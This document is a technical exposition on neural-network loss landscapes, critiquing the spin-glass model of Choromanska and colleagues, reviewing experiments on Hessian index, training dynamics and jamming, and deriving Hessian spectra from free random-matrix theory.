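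The effect of this step is clearest if the inputs stay shared and the earlier steps are kept. The loss is then a constant plus a multiple of x̄ᵀW₁W₂⋯Wₚ, where x̄ is the average of the training inputs, each weighted by its label. Suppose also that the sum of all squared weights is fixed at s.

Any two vectors x̄ differ only by a rotation and a change of length. W₁ can absorb the rotation without changing the sum of squares, so the surface has the same shape for every data set, up to scale. Random data therefore contribute no disorder, which a spin glass requires.

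The critical points of this surface can be found by hand. At a critical point on the sphere, the gradient with respect to each Wₖ is a multiple of Wₖ. This gradient is also an outer product of two vectors, one from the layers below and one from the layers above. So if the output isn't zero, each Wₖ has rank one, its singular vectors align with those of the adjacent layers, and its squared entries sum to s/p. Then x̄ᵀW₁⋯Wₚ is either m or −m, where m = |x̄|(s/p)^(p/2).

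So the surface has at most three critical levels, −m, 0 and m, and every local minimum is global. Points at level zero cannot be minima, because a function that is linear in each weight separately takes both positive and negative values near any of its zeros.

If the numbers on the paths are independent, then after the weight-sharing step described below, the covariance between the energies at two weight settings depends only on their overlap, as in the p-spin glass. The semicircular Hessian spectrum, the exponentially many minima, the threshold −E∞ and the layers below it all follow from that covariance. With shared inputs, the covariance depends instead on the products W₁⋯Wₚ at the two settings, and none of those results applies. There would then be no poor local minima, so the claim that they are rare would still hold, but only for a network whose units have been averaged out.

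### Replacing 88,500 weights with 199

The glass has Λ variables, and the network has many more weights. Choromanska and colleagues assume that a network with only Λ distinct weight values, repeated across its connections, classifies almost as well as the original. They cite experiments in which up to 95 per cent of a network's weights were redundant. In the example, 95 per cent redundancy would leave 4,425 weights, but the glass has only 199 variables, or 0.2 per cent of the original number of weights. The gap widens as the network grows. If every layer, including the input, has n units, Λ equals n while the number of weights grows like n².

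They also prove that if the two networks disagree on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, their predicted classes have a correlation of at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.82 for a 5 per cent disagreement. But the bound compares classifications, not derivatives, so it does not constrain the Hessian. Let T be the 88,500 × 199 matrix that assigns a shared value to each connection. The Hessian with respect to the shared values is TᵀHT, which contains the curvature only along directions in which all the copies of a value move together. A minimum over the 199 values can therefore be a saddle when the 88,500 weights can move separately.

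A further assumption, uniformity, is that the shared values are spread evenly over the network, so that every ordered combination of p values occurs on about the same number of paths. With Λ values, each combination occurs exactly once. If the counts are equal only to within a factor c, the correlation between the original and idealised outputs is at least 1/c², which is only 0.25 for c = 2.

Real networks don't mix their weights in this way, because each path uses one weight from each layer. With a linear loss, the second derivative for any two weights in the same layer is therefore exactly zero. These zeros fill square blocks along the diagonal of H, which make up about 80 per cent of its entries in the example. A GOE matrix has no such blocks, so the semicircle for S depends on uniformity as well as on independent inputs.

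### The sphere

The last assumption fixes the sum of the squared weights at a constant times Λ. Rescaling the weights then turns the loss into C₁ + C₂U(w), where C₁ and C₂ are constants and U is the p-spin energy. The weights are the spins, and the independent Gaussian numbers on the paths are the random coefficients J. Choromanska and colleagues could then apply Auffinger and colleagues' results on the threshold and the layers.

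In practice the size of the weights changes during training. Baskerville and colleagues consider the spherical constraint easy to justify because many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In this model, however, such a penalty cannot replace the constraint. Along a ray from the origin on which the energy is negative, the energy falls as −rᵖ while the penalty grows as r². For p of 3 or more, any critical point away from the origin is therefore a maximum along its ray, and beyond it the loss falls without limit. The glass has minima away from the origin only because the constraint fixes the size of the weights. A real hinge loss cannot fall below zero, but replacing its maximum with a coin flip removed that lower bound.

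### Linear networks with fewer assumptions

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) acknowledged in *Open Problem* that the connection between deep networks and spin glasses rests on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions" and asked whether some of them could be dropped.

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) gave a partial answer without using a spin glass. It proved that for deep linear networks of any depth and width, trained with the squared loss, the loss is neither convex nor concave, every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle. This agrees with the shared-input calculation above, but under a more realistic loss and with no spherical constraint. It differs from the spin-glass picture, in which there are exponentially many local minima with slightly different loss values.

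He also showed that networks with more than three layers have "bad" saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, while networks with three layers do not. His count includes the input and output layers, so three layers means two weight matrices. In the two-weight network of the first section, the Hessian at the origin has a negative eigenvalue. Adding a third weight, so that f = abc, gives the simplest example of a bad saddle. With target 1, every second derivative of the loss is zero at a = b = c = 0, so the Hessian is the zero matrix and the index is 0, yet the loss falls when all three weights increase together. Sorting critical points by index, as the spin-glass theory does, would therefore group this saddle with the minima.

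Kawaguchi extended all four statements to nonlinear networks by using an independence assumption from earlier work to reduce the networks to a linear model. Such a reduction can lose features like the flat region at a loss of ½ in the one-unit ReLU network. He acknowledged that a gap between theory and practice remained.

### Other activation functions

The spin-glass derivation relies on a ReLU consisting of two straight pieces that pass through the origin. Baskerville and colleagues extended it to any activation function that a finite number of straight pieces can approximate closely. A piece that misses the origin adds a constant to the signal, which passes through only the remaining layers. The path sum therefore gains terms of degree lower than p, with coefficients that do not depend on the data. They also allowed several outputs. For the cross-entropy, they approximated the loss by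 the gap between the largest score and the correct one, then treated which score is largest as random, which makes the loss linear again.

They found the same number of critical points as for the pure glass, to leading exponential order. The extra terms add a matrix of rank two to the GOE matrix in the Hessian, and two eigenvalues among Λ cannot change an exponential growth rate. The activation function affects only the factor in front of the exponential. Their result on the layers is looser than the original. They could not exclude saddles of index 1 or 2 in the lowest band, where the pure glass has only minima, because their proof counts neighbouring indices together.

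The calculation may miss some deep minima. The added terms are powers of the sum of the weights, (Σ wᵢ)^(p−ℓ) for a constant that enters at layer ℓ. Baskerville and colleagues evaluated them at a pole of the sphere, where the sum is √Λ, about its size at a typical point. But where all the weights are nearly equal, the sum is close to Λ. For p = 4, the largest added term is then of order Λ³, while the depth of the spin glass is of order Λ^2.5 on the same scale. Unless the coefficient of that term averages to zero, the added terms dominate there, and the loss can fall far below the band.

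Baskerville and colleagues concluded that the spin-glass result does not depend on the ReLU, but that the leading-order theory does not capture the large effect the choice of activation function has on training in practice. They still assumed Gaussian data, independent switching, and shared weights constrained to a sphere.

### Residual networks

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input, so a signal can skip the layer. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, worked out what this does to the path sum. Paths now come in every length r from 1 to p, and the loss becomes a mixture of spin glasses of different degrees. The weight of degree r in the mixture is

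ε_r ∝ C(p−1, r−1) βʳ

where the binomial coefficient C(p−1, r−1) counts the ways to choose which layers a path passes through. The number β is proportional to the layer width, the typical size of the weights and the probability that a unit is on. With a common initialisation, β equals that probability.

In a very deep network, nearly all the mixture is concentrated near r = pβ/(1 + β). If half the units are on, β is ½ and the dominant paths cross a third of the layers. A network with 100 layers therefore initially has roughly the loss surface of a 33-spin glass.

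The number of critical points also falls. For such mixtures, the mean number of critical points of any fixed index grows at a rate of

½ ln t − (t − 1)/(t + 1)

per variable, where t is the average of r(r − 1) divided by the average of r, both weighted by ε_r². This rate rises with t. The largest possible t is p − 1, which only a plain network of depth p attains. A residual network therefore has fewer low-index critical points than a plain network of the same depth. With p = 10 and β = ½, the rate is 0.057, against 0.299 for the plain network.

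The surface changes during training because β grows with the weights. Littwin and Wolf argue that once the gradient from the long paths dominates, gradient descent increases the scale of the weights, which shifts the mixture towards higher degrees and raises the number of low-index critical points. They suggest this does little harm, since the loss is already low by then. In a ten-layer residual network they trained to tell apart 50 Gaussian clusters, the scale parameters grew steadily, except in the first layer, which signals cannot skip.

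Littwin and Wolf state that the assumptions they took from Choromanska and colleagues do not hold. They did narrow the role of one, that inputs on different paths are independent. Their mixture formula requires only that the inputs be Gaussian. They assume independence only when they count critical points, but their comparison with plain networks depends on that count.

### Two coupled glasses

A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, such as images, and the discriminator tries to tell it from real data. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) modelled the pair as two coupled spin glasses in *A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They assumed the spin-glass model instead of deriving it from a network, and justified it by the earlier derivations.

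One glass, ℓ_D, depends on the discriminator's weights and represents the loss on real data. The other, ℓ_G, depends on both sets of weights and represents the loss on generated data. The discriminator minimises ℓ_D − σℓ_G and the generator minimises σℓ_G, where σ is the scale of the noise. Each set of weights lies on its own sphere. At a critical point, neither network can lower its loss to first order by changing its own weights.

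The layers become regions in a plane with one network's loss on each axis. Critical points with few downward directions again lie at low losses, but along the edge of the region, a lower loss for one network means a higher loss for the other. At one end the generator's loss is low and the discriminator's is high, at the other end the reverse, and in between both are moderate. Baskerville and colleagues match the first end to a discriminator that accepts everything as real and the second to a generator whose output is easy to spot, both familiar training failures. The spin glass has minima at both ends and in the middle, which would help explain why such pairs are harder to train than single networks.

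The general picture is more reliable than its details. The paper uses a covariance for ℓ_G that depends on the sum of the two overlaps, but its definition of ℓ_G gives a covariance that is a product of powers of the overlaps. The bands it plots are therefore for a somewhat different spin glass from the one it defines.

They compared the predictions with experiments on a generator and discriminator trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs, with 30 runs for each noise scale σ. In both theory and experiment, the generator's lowest loss dropped sharply as σ rose from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³ and then levelled off. The discriminator's lowest loss was smallest near σ = 0.01 in the theory and near 0.1 in the experiments, where results varied widely between runs. The theory also predicted that the relative size of the two networks would not affect the generator's loss, but in the experiments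 the generator did worse when the discriminator was much larger. They list as a limitation that depth has no interesting effect in the model beyond three layers.

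## Do real networks train like spin glasses?

The derivation of the spin-glass model leaves out so much of the network that only experiments can show whether the analogy holds. If it does, critical points with a higher loss should have a higher index, and the minima of large networks should lie in a narrow band of loss. During training, the weights should move more and more slowly and get stuck above the lowest loss, as a suddenly cooled glass gets stuck above its lowest energy.

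### Does the index rise with the loss?

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues ran the first test in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They tested a prediction from Bray and Dean's work on Gaussian random functions, that nearly all critical points at a given energy have about the same index.

Gradient descent moves away from saddles, so they searched with Newton's method, which is attracted to them. At a displacement u from the turning point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is λu. Newton's method divides this by λ and steps by −u, which lands on the turning point whether the loss has a minimum or a maximum there.

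The networks were small, and the images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Of the 200 searches on MNIST, half started near weights saved during 20 training runs and half at random weights. The CIFAR-10 searches started from 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 passes through the data.

The critical points they found lay along a rising curve of index against error. The Hessian spectrum also shifted left as the error rose, as the spin glass predicts. But it was not a semicircle, and it had a large peak at zero, which the spin glass does not predict.

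An index that rises with the loss is weak evidence for a spin glass. The Gauss–Newton part G of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, and the residual part S shrinks as the errors shrink. As long as G does not shrink as fast as S, the index will tend to fall with the loss, whether or not S resembles a random matrix.

Dauphin and colleagues also argued that saddles, rather than poor minima, slow training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from mini-batches, stalled at an error of 1.0 on a network with seven hidden layers. The error fell to 0.57, against a previous best of 0.69, when they switched to a method that divides each component of the gradient by |λ|, so that it speeds up along directions that curve downwards instead of reversing. This method also speeds up along flat directions that curve upwards, so the gain alone does not prove that a saddle was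 responsible. In a recurrent network, however, a damped Newton method without this treatment of negative curvature helped little.

### Does the search find critical points?

Newton's method solves Hp = −g for the step p, where H is the Hessian. If a nonzero gradient g lies entirely in directions where H has zero eigenvalues, no step solves the equation, and the usual approximate solution is p = 0. The search then stops although the loss still has a slope. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such points gradient-flat.

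Part of their example shows the problem in one variable. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has slope x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. The slope also has a local minimum of 3.34 at x = √2, where the second derivative is zero. A search that starts at x = 3 and reduces the slope step by step ends at √2, which is not a critical point.

The first test of the Newton method used a linear network whose critical points are known exactly. The method recovered the correct relation between loss and index when only points with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰ were accepted. With a cut-off of 10⁻², the recovered relation was far from correct.

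They then ran 100 searches on a nonlinear network with two hidden layers, which learned to reproduce MNIST images of 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 per cent of the searches ended at likely critical points. Another 28 per cent ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. When they plotted the flattest point of each search, index again rose with loss, although most of these points were not critical. The likely critical points did not follow this pattern. They had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero, and a low but nonzero index.

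Frye and colleagues could not repeat the 2014 search exactly, because the 2014 paper omits details such as the gradient cut-off. They noted that one of its Newton methods appears to have stopped at a gradient norm of about 1, and they raised a similar doubt about Pennington and Bahri's later searches. Their own networks were very small, though they expected larger ones to have even more gradient-flat regions.

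In the spherical glass, the energy determines the spectrum at every point, so a rising curve at ordinary points is consistent with the analogy. The result does undermine the conclusion drawn from the curve, that a network's high-loss critical points are all saddles. Frye and colleagues found a poor local minimum in a network large enough to memorise 50 images with random labels.

### Do large networks end in a narrow band?

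To test the band directly, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units on 10 × 10 MNIST images, each from random weights and for 200 passes through the data. They also ran SGD from 1,000 starting points on spin glasses with 25 to 500 variables. The spin glasses' final energies gathered around the threshold −E∞ as the number of variables grew. The spread of the networks' final losses also narrowed with width, even after the losses were rescaled to offset the drop in loss as width increased.

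The networks are not a close match for the theory they were meant to test. They have one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, which makes the corresponding model the trivial 2-spin glass, with no band of minima. The plots also show test loss, measured on new images, while the theory concerns training loss. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so a narrow spread in one need not mean a narrow spread in the other. The authors took the weak correlation as a sign that searching for the global minimum does little to improve performance on new data.

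They also computed the Hessian at the end of training for networks of 10 to 100 units. The index, measured as the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, was either zero or of the order of 0.01. Such a network with 25 units has about 2,750 weights, so an index of 0.01 means about 27 negative eigenvalues. By the 3/2 law, a critical point with that index in a large spin glass would lie about 6.5 per cent above the threshold. They set every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero, so the count leaves out weak negative curvature. The experiment still shows that SGD had not stopped at saddles of high index.

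### Why does training slow down?

After a quench, a sudden drop in temperature, the spherical p-spin glass slows down because its Hessian has fewer and fewer negative eigenvalues and the remaining routes downhill become almost flat. The energy approaches the threshold, where the highest and widest minima lie, and never gets near the lowest minimum. Barrier crossing, the common picture of how a glass evolves, takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, so in a large system it plays no part on shorter time scales.

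Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared this behaviour with the training of networks. They measured how far the weights move in a time t after a waiting time t_w:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/P) Σᵢ (wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t))²

In a stationary system Δ depends only on t, but in an aging system it also depends on t_w, because the system moves more slowly the longer it has been running.

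They solved the equations of a 3-spin glass model cooled from infinite temperature to 0.5, below the temperature of 0.612 at which its dynamics become glassy. Δ rises to a plateau, a sign that the system is partly frozen, and leaves the plateau later as t_w grows. They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on MNIST and CIFAR images, using SGD with a constant learning rate. In most cases they kept training long after the training accuracy reached 100%.

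All four networks behaved similarly. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. During this second stage the weights aged, as in a glass, but the aging stopped once the loss was close to zero. The curves for different waiting times then fell on top of one another when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, which indicates random diffusion near the bottom of the loss surface. The glass, by contrast, keeps aging and never reaches the bottom. The networks' curves also had no plateau.

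Barriers do not explain the slowdown in the networks either. The network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, although it resembles a model that provably has no barriers when it is wide enough. The authors attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. The evidence for the final diffusion is weaker for large networks because the 18-layer run was too short to fully reach that stage and the curves matched less well in deeper residual networks.

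They then reduced the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. As in the 3-spin glass, the loss levelled off well above zero, the curves for different waiting times coincided at short times, and aging continued. They conjectured a transition between a glassy phase, in which networks have too few weights to fit the data, and an easy phase, in which they have more than enough.

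Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, also found a mixed result when they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with added random noise, whose strength acts as a temperature. Relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights showed no caging, the long confinement of a glass particle by its neighbours. At low temperatures the weights did age, and their overlap with earlier values decayed as time to the power of about −0.5, which agrees with a standard theory of structural glasses.

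### Jamming as a rival analogy

In the spin-glass model, the capacity ratio φ does not affect the shape of the loss surface, but the experiment with 10 hidden units suggests that φ is decisive. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) proposes a different physical model in which φ is decisive. Particles that repel only on contact can move freely at low density. Above a critical density they must overlap, and the packing jams into a solid. In the analogy, each training example is a possible contact, and a network jams when it has too many examples to fit.

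The analogy is exact in form for the squared hinge loss ½ max(0, ½ − yf)², where the label y is 1 or −1. An example adds to this loss only if the network has not fitted it with a margin of ½. Suppose that M of the N examples remain unfitted and that a fraction C₀ of the eigenvalues of S are negative. By the rank bound, G is zero on a subspace of dimension at least P − M, and S is negative on a subspace of dimension C₀P. If M is less than C₀P, their dimensions add up to more than P, so the two subspaces share a direction. In that direction G is zero and S is negative, so the loss curves downwards and the point is not a minimum.

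A minimum with positive loss therefore needs at least C₀P unfitted examples. Since M cannot exceed N, no such minimum exists when φ is above 1/C₀. This prediction about the index does not require S to have a semicircular spectrum or the loss to be near any threshold energy.

For ReLU networks and random data, Geiger and colleagues argue that the spectrum of S is symmetric, so C₀ is ½. The kinks in a ReLU network's loss can hold the weights in place even where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which weakens the bound to φ > 4. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the group measured C₀ ≈ 0.43, which gives a bound of about 2.3.

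Real networks did much better than the bound. Networks with about 8,000 weights fitted random labels until there were about 2.8 examples per weight, or φ ≈ 0.36. Depth made almost no difference. At the transition, the number of unfitted examples per weight jumped from zero to about 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the eigenvalues of G at exactly zero. On MNIST it jumped to about 0.5, which leaves half of the eigenvalues at zero. The other eigenvalues of G form a continuous band, separated from zero by a gap. In the full Hessian, S spreads out this spike at zero by an amount proportional to the square root of the loss. The semicircular spectrum of a spin glass has neither the spike nor the gap.

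The measured index depended on the activation function. A tanh network with 2,232 weights, trained on 11,000 random examples, had 11 negative eigenvalues after 10 million steps and 6 after 100 million, all of them tiny. In ReLU networks, about 10 per cent of the eigenvalues were negative at the end of training. The kinks in the ReLU function may stabilise those directions, or training may not have reached a minimum. Beyond the transition, when a network fits every example with some margin left over, this loss is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the weights, so the Hessian is the zero matrix.

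The argument assumes that C₀ does not shrink as networks grow and that nearly all the weights affect the output. A badly initialised network that gives the same output for every input can still get stuck. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the transition is harder to see with it. Jamming also does not eliminate glassy behaviour entirely. Near the transition, the amounts by which examples miss or exceed the margin follow power laws, and in jammed packings such power laws accompany sudden collective rearrangements.

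### Which minima does gradient descent reach?

Even a correct count of critical points need not describe training, because gradient descent may end at unusual ones. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, demonstrated this in a model where the task is to recover a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor, an array with p indices. The loss is a mixture of a 2-spin and a p-spin glass, plus terms that reward overlap with the hidden vector. At critical points with no such overlap, the Hessian is, up to scale,

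H = W + t·I − θ·eeᵀ

Here W is a GOE matrix whose semicircle has radius 2, t rises as the energy falls, and e is the direction towards the hidden vector. The strength θ grows with the quality of the data. When θ is at most 1, the last term leaves the edge of the spectrum unchanged. When θ is above 1, one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle and sits at t − θ − 1/θ. This change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

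Minima at the threshold energy have t = 2, so their outlier sits at −(θ − 1)²/θ, which is negative as soon as it appears. These minima then become saddles with one downward direction, which points towards the hidden vector. A deeper minimum with t = 2.1 stays a minimum until θ reaches about 1.37. Gradient descent from a random start approaches the threshold energy, so it escapes along the downward direction while the deeper minima still exist.

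With p = 3 and tensor noise of variance 1, the formula predicts that gradient descent will succeed once the inverse of the matrix noise variance exceeds 2. At 2.3, gradient descent avoids the exponentially many poor minima that remain, and by 2.7 those minima have disappeared. The predicted boundary agrees with earlier numerical estimates, though Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe it as a conjecture that needs a rigorous proof.

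According to *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima* (2024), the threshold energy does not determine where even simple gradient descent stops in mean-field models. The minima that algorithms reach are marginal, meaning that their Hessian spectrum extends down to zero, although saddles and minima with a gap above zero outnumber them. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) suggests that a general theory will be hard to find, since there are signs that the end point depends on the early part of the path. It adds that SGD's noise makes its dynamics rather different from those of plain gradient descent.

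Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, give the best evidence so far that counting local minima can predict which ones gradient descent finds. They studied phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from the absolute values of its dot products with random data vectors. The loss is a sum over examples, as in a neural network, so they could not rely on Gaussian formulas. They used the Kac–Rice method to compute the energy and Hessian spectrum of typical local minima, then ran gradient descent in 512 dimensions. The minima where it got stuck had energies close to the most common predicted value, and their Hessian spectra matched the prediction in both the bulk and the tails.

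The predicted boundary between success and failure was accurate when the weights started with no overlap with the hidden vector, and less accurate for larger initial overlaps. To reduce finite-size effects, Maillard and colleagues held the overlap fixed for an initial period before releasing the weights. Their model has one layer of weights and Gaussian data, so the result answers the objection in principle but doesn't settle it for deep networks.

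### Neurons as spins

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) uses the term "spin glass" in a different sense. It takes a network with fixed weights and treats each neuron as a spin with value 1 or −1. The weight between two neurons becomes the strength of their interaction, and signals can pass in both directions. The energy is defined for a pattern of neuron states and does not include the loss, whereas in the loss-surface analogy the weights are the spins and the loss is the energy.

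Li draws 1,000 random patterns at each temperature, with low-energy patterns more likely, and measures how much they overlap. For networks with three layers of 256 units, trained to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, the overlap at low temperature was clearly higher than for untrained networks. The overlap began to rise only after the loss and the test accuracy had levelled off. Because the spins take only two values, Li's energy has no Hessian, and these experiments do not test whether the loss surface resembles the energy surface of a spin glass.

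## How is the spectrum predicted by adding two random matrices?

The spin-glass derivation uses a loss that is linear in the output, so the Gauss–Newton part G drops out and the Hessian is the residual part S alone. Pennington and Bahri used the squared error and kept both parts. They modelled G and S as large random matrices and computed the spectrum of their sum. The prediction depends on two numbers, the capacity ratio φ = P/(NK) and the energy ε, which here is the loss divided by the number of outputs, or half the mean squared error per output.

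### Why eigenvalues do not simply add

The spectrum of G + S depends on how the eigenvectors of G and S line up, as well as on the spectra of G and S. For example, G and S could be symmetric 2 × 2 matrices that each have eigenvalues 1 and −1. If they have the same eigenvectors, G + S has eigenvalues 2 and −2 when the signs match, or 0 twice when the signs are opposed. If the eigenvectors of S are rotated by 45 degrees from those of G, the sum has eigenvalues ±√2.

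Generically, the eigenvectors of one large matrix have no special relation to those of another, as happens after rotating one of the matrices by a random orthogonal matrix. Free independence makes this precise. Write τ(M) for the average eigenvalue of M. Two large matrices A and B are freely independent if τ is zero for every alternating product p₁(A)q₁(B)p₂(A)q₂(B)⋯ in which each factor is a polynomial with τ equal to zero. For example, if A and B have average eigenvalue zero, then τ(ABAB) = 0. For two diagonal matrices with independent random entries, τ(ABAB) would be τ(A²)τ(B²), so free independence is different from ordinary independence of the eigenvalues.

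Independent Gaussian matrices are provably free in the limit of large size; *Euclidean random matrices and their applications in physics* (2013) reviews this result. In the same limit, a GOE matrix is also free from any fixed matrix whose spectrum converges, a standard theorem that *On concavity of TAP free energy in the SK model* (2022) uses. No such theorem covers G and S in a network, because both depend on the same weights and data.

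### The recipe

The method needs two transforms of a spectrum. The Stieltjes transform is the function g(z) from the derivation of the semicircle law, the average of 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues, and its imaginary part near the real axis gives the spectral density. The R-transform comes from reading the same relation backwards, with z as a function of g:

R(g) = z(g) − 1/g

If every eigenvalue equals a, then g = 1/(z − a) and R is the constant a. In general R(g) begins with the average eigenvalue, followed by the variance of the eigenvalues times g. When two matrices are freely independent, the R-transform of their sum is the sum of their R-transforms. The recipe for the spectrum of A + B has four steps:

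1. Compute g(z) for A and for B from their spectral densities.
2. Solve each for z as a function of g, and subtract 1/g to get R_A and R_B.
3. Add the two R-transforms.
4. Solve R_A(g) + R_B(g) + 1/g = z for g, and read the density off its imaginary part.

Suppose half the eigenvalues of each matrix are 1 and the other half are −1. Step 1 gives g = z/(z² − 1), and step 2 gives R(g) = (√(1 + 4g²) − 1)/(2g). Doubling this and adding 1/g gives z = √(1 + 4g²)/g, so g = 1/√(z² − 4). The density is 1/(π√(4 − λ²)) between −2 and 2, lowest in the middle and highest at the two ends. The sum of two independent coin tosses of ±1 would instead be 0 half the time and ±2 otherwise.

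### A Wishart matrix plus a Wigner matrix

In the simplest version of the model, G is a Wishart matrix (a sample covariance matrix of independent Gaussian entries) and S is a Wigner matrix, specifically a GOE matrix.

G is an average of NK matrices, one for each output on each example, and each of these has a single non-zero eigenvalue. Scale the model so that each comes from a random vector with P independent entries of variance 1. The eigenvalue is then P/(NK) = φ, and for large P step 2 gives R(g) = φ/(P(1 − φg)) for one such matrix. The vectors are independent, so the R-transforms add, and there are NK = P/φ of them:

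R_G(g) = 1/(1 − φg)

This is the R-transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law with c = φ and σ = 1. For a semicircle of variance σ², the relation g = 1/(z − σ²g) gives R(g) = σ²g. S is linear in the errors, whose variance is 2ε, and Pennington and Bahri therefore set σ² = 2ε:

R_S(g) = 2εg

Step 4 becomes 1/(1 − φg) + 2εg + 1/g = z. Multiplying out the fractions gives a cubic equation for the Stieltjes transform of the Hessian:

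2εφg³ − (2ε + zφ)g² + (z + φ − 1)g − 1 = 0

If the cubic equation has three real solutions at a real z = λ, the density at λ is zero. Otherwise it has one real solution and a complex conjugate pair, whose imaginary part gives the density. At ε = 0 the cubic reduces to the quadratic equation for the Marchenko–Pastur law, and when ε is large the semicircle dominates.

The average eigenvalue stays at 1 throughout, while the variance, φ + 2ε, grows with the energy. Solving the cubic for φ = ½ gives these spectra:

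| Energy ε | Range of the eigenvalues | Share that are negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0 |
| 0.0113 | 0 to 2.93 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.05 to 2.95 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | −0.39 to 3.08 | 11% |
| 1 | −2.08 to 4.29 | 30% |

In the spherical spin glass, a change in energy shifts the semicircle along the axis without changing its shape. In this model, a rise in energy widens the spectrum on both sides, and the left edge crosses zero only because S spreads out eigenvalues that would be above zero under G alone. The share of negative eigenvalues approaches one half only as ε goes to infinity, whereas half of the eigenvalues are negative at a random point of the spin glass.

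### The critical energy

The critical energy ε_c is the energy at which the left edge reaches zero. Critical points with less energy are minima, and those with more are saddles. At an edge two solutions of the cubic coincide, so its discriminant vanishes. Setting z = 0 and dividing out a factor of ε leaves a quadratic equation,

8ε² − (1 − 20φ − 8φ²)ε − 2φ(1 − φ)³ = 0

with the positive solution

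ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2))/16

The value of ε_c is about 0.044 for φ = ¼, 0.011 for φ = ½ and 0.0013 for φ = ¾. When data are plentiful, φ is close to zero and all the eigenvalues of G are close to 1, so ε_c approaches ⅛, the energy at which the semicircle's radius 2√(2ε) reaches 1. As φ approaches 1, ε_c falls to zero like 2(1 − φ)³/27, because the lowest non-zero eigenvalues of G approach zero and even a small S can make them negative.

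When φ is above 1, some eigenvalues of G are exactly zero, and any positive energy makes some eigenvalues of the Hessian negative. For very small ε, S spreads the zeros into a narrow semicircle around zero, and the index is close to ½(1 − 1/φ). With twice as many weights as constraints, a quarter of the eigenvalues would be negative at an arbitrarily small positive loss. In this model, therefore, an overparameterised network's only minima have zero loss.

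Just above ε_c the index α, as a fraction of all eigenvalues, obeys the 3/2 law,

α ≈ α₀(φ) ((ε − ε_c)/ε_c)^(3/2)

for the same reason as in the spin glass, that the spectrum has a square-root edge moving smoothly through zero. At φ = ½ the coefficient α₀ is about 0.034. The law is accurate only close to the threshold. At ε = 0.013, which is 15 per cent above ε_c, it gives 0.20 per cent and the exact index is 0.18 per cent. At ε = 0.02 it gives 2.3 per cent against an exact 1.5.

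*Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices* (2018) gives a closed formula for the index at any ε and φ, and the values in the table agree with it. The formula also agrees well with the paper's numerical estimates from large random matrices of this kind. This confirms the algebra but does not test whether a network's Hessian resembles such a matrix.

### What happens when some of the weights are frozen

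*Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the cubic to predict, from a small submatrix, the spectrum of a matrix too large to handle. If the eigenvectors are in generic position, keeping a random fraction t of the rows and the same columns changes R(g) into R(tg). For the Hessian, this is the same as freezing all the other weights. In the Wishart-plus-Wigner model, the submatrix has the same law as the full matrix, with φ replaced by tφ and ε by tε.

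Taking a piece of the matrix can change the index a lot. In one example from Ameli and colleagues, the full matrix has φ = ¾, ε = 0.1 and 6000 rows, of which they kept 2000. By the formulas above, about 16 per cent of the full matrix's eigenvalues are negative. The piece has φ = ¼ and ε = 0.033, which is below the critical value of 0.044, so it has no negative eigenvalues. A point that is a minimum when only a third of the weights can vary may therefore be a saddle with hundreds of downward directions when all of them can. Anyone who measures the index on a sample of the weights has to correct for this. Ameli and colleagues do so by fitting a polynomial equation to the piece's Stieltjes transform and reversing the change of R.

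### One hidden layer of ReLUs

Unlike a Wigner matrix, S in a real network has some entries that are zero. Pennington and Bahri refined the model for a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of n ReLUs and n outputs, without biases. It has 2n² weights, so φ = 2n/N.

Since two weights in the same layer have a second derivative of zero, S has non-zero entries only in its two off-diagonal blocks. Even there, an incoming weight and an outgoing weight interact only if they belong to the same hidden unit. For hidden unit k, the entry that links input b to output j is

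M_k(j, b) = (1/N) Σ (error on output j) × (input b), summed over the examples for which unit k is on

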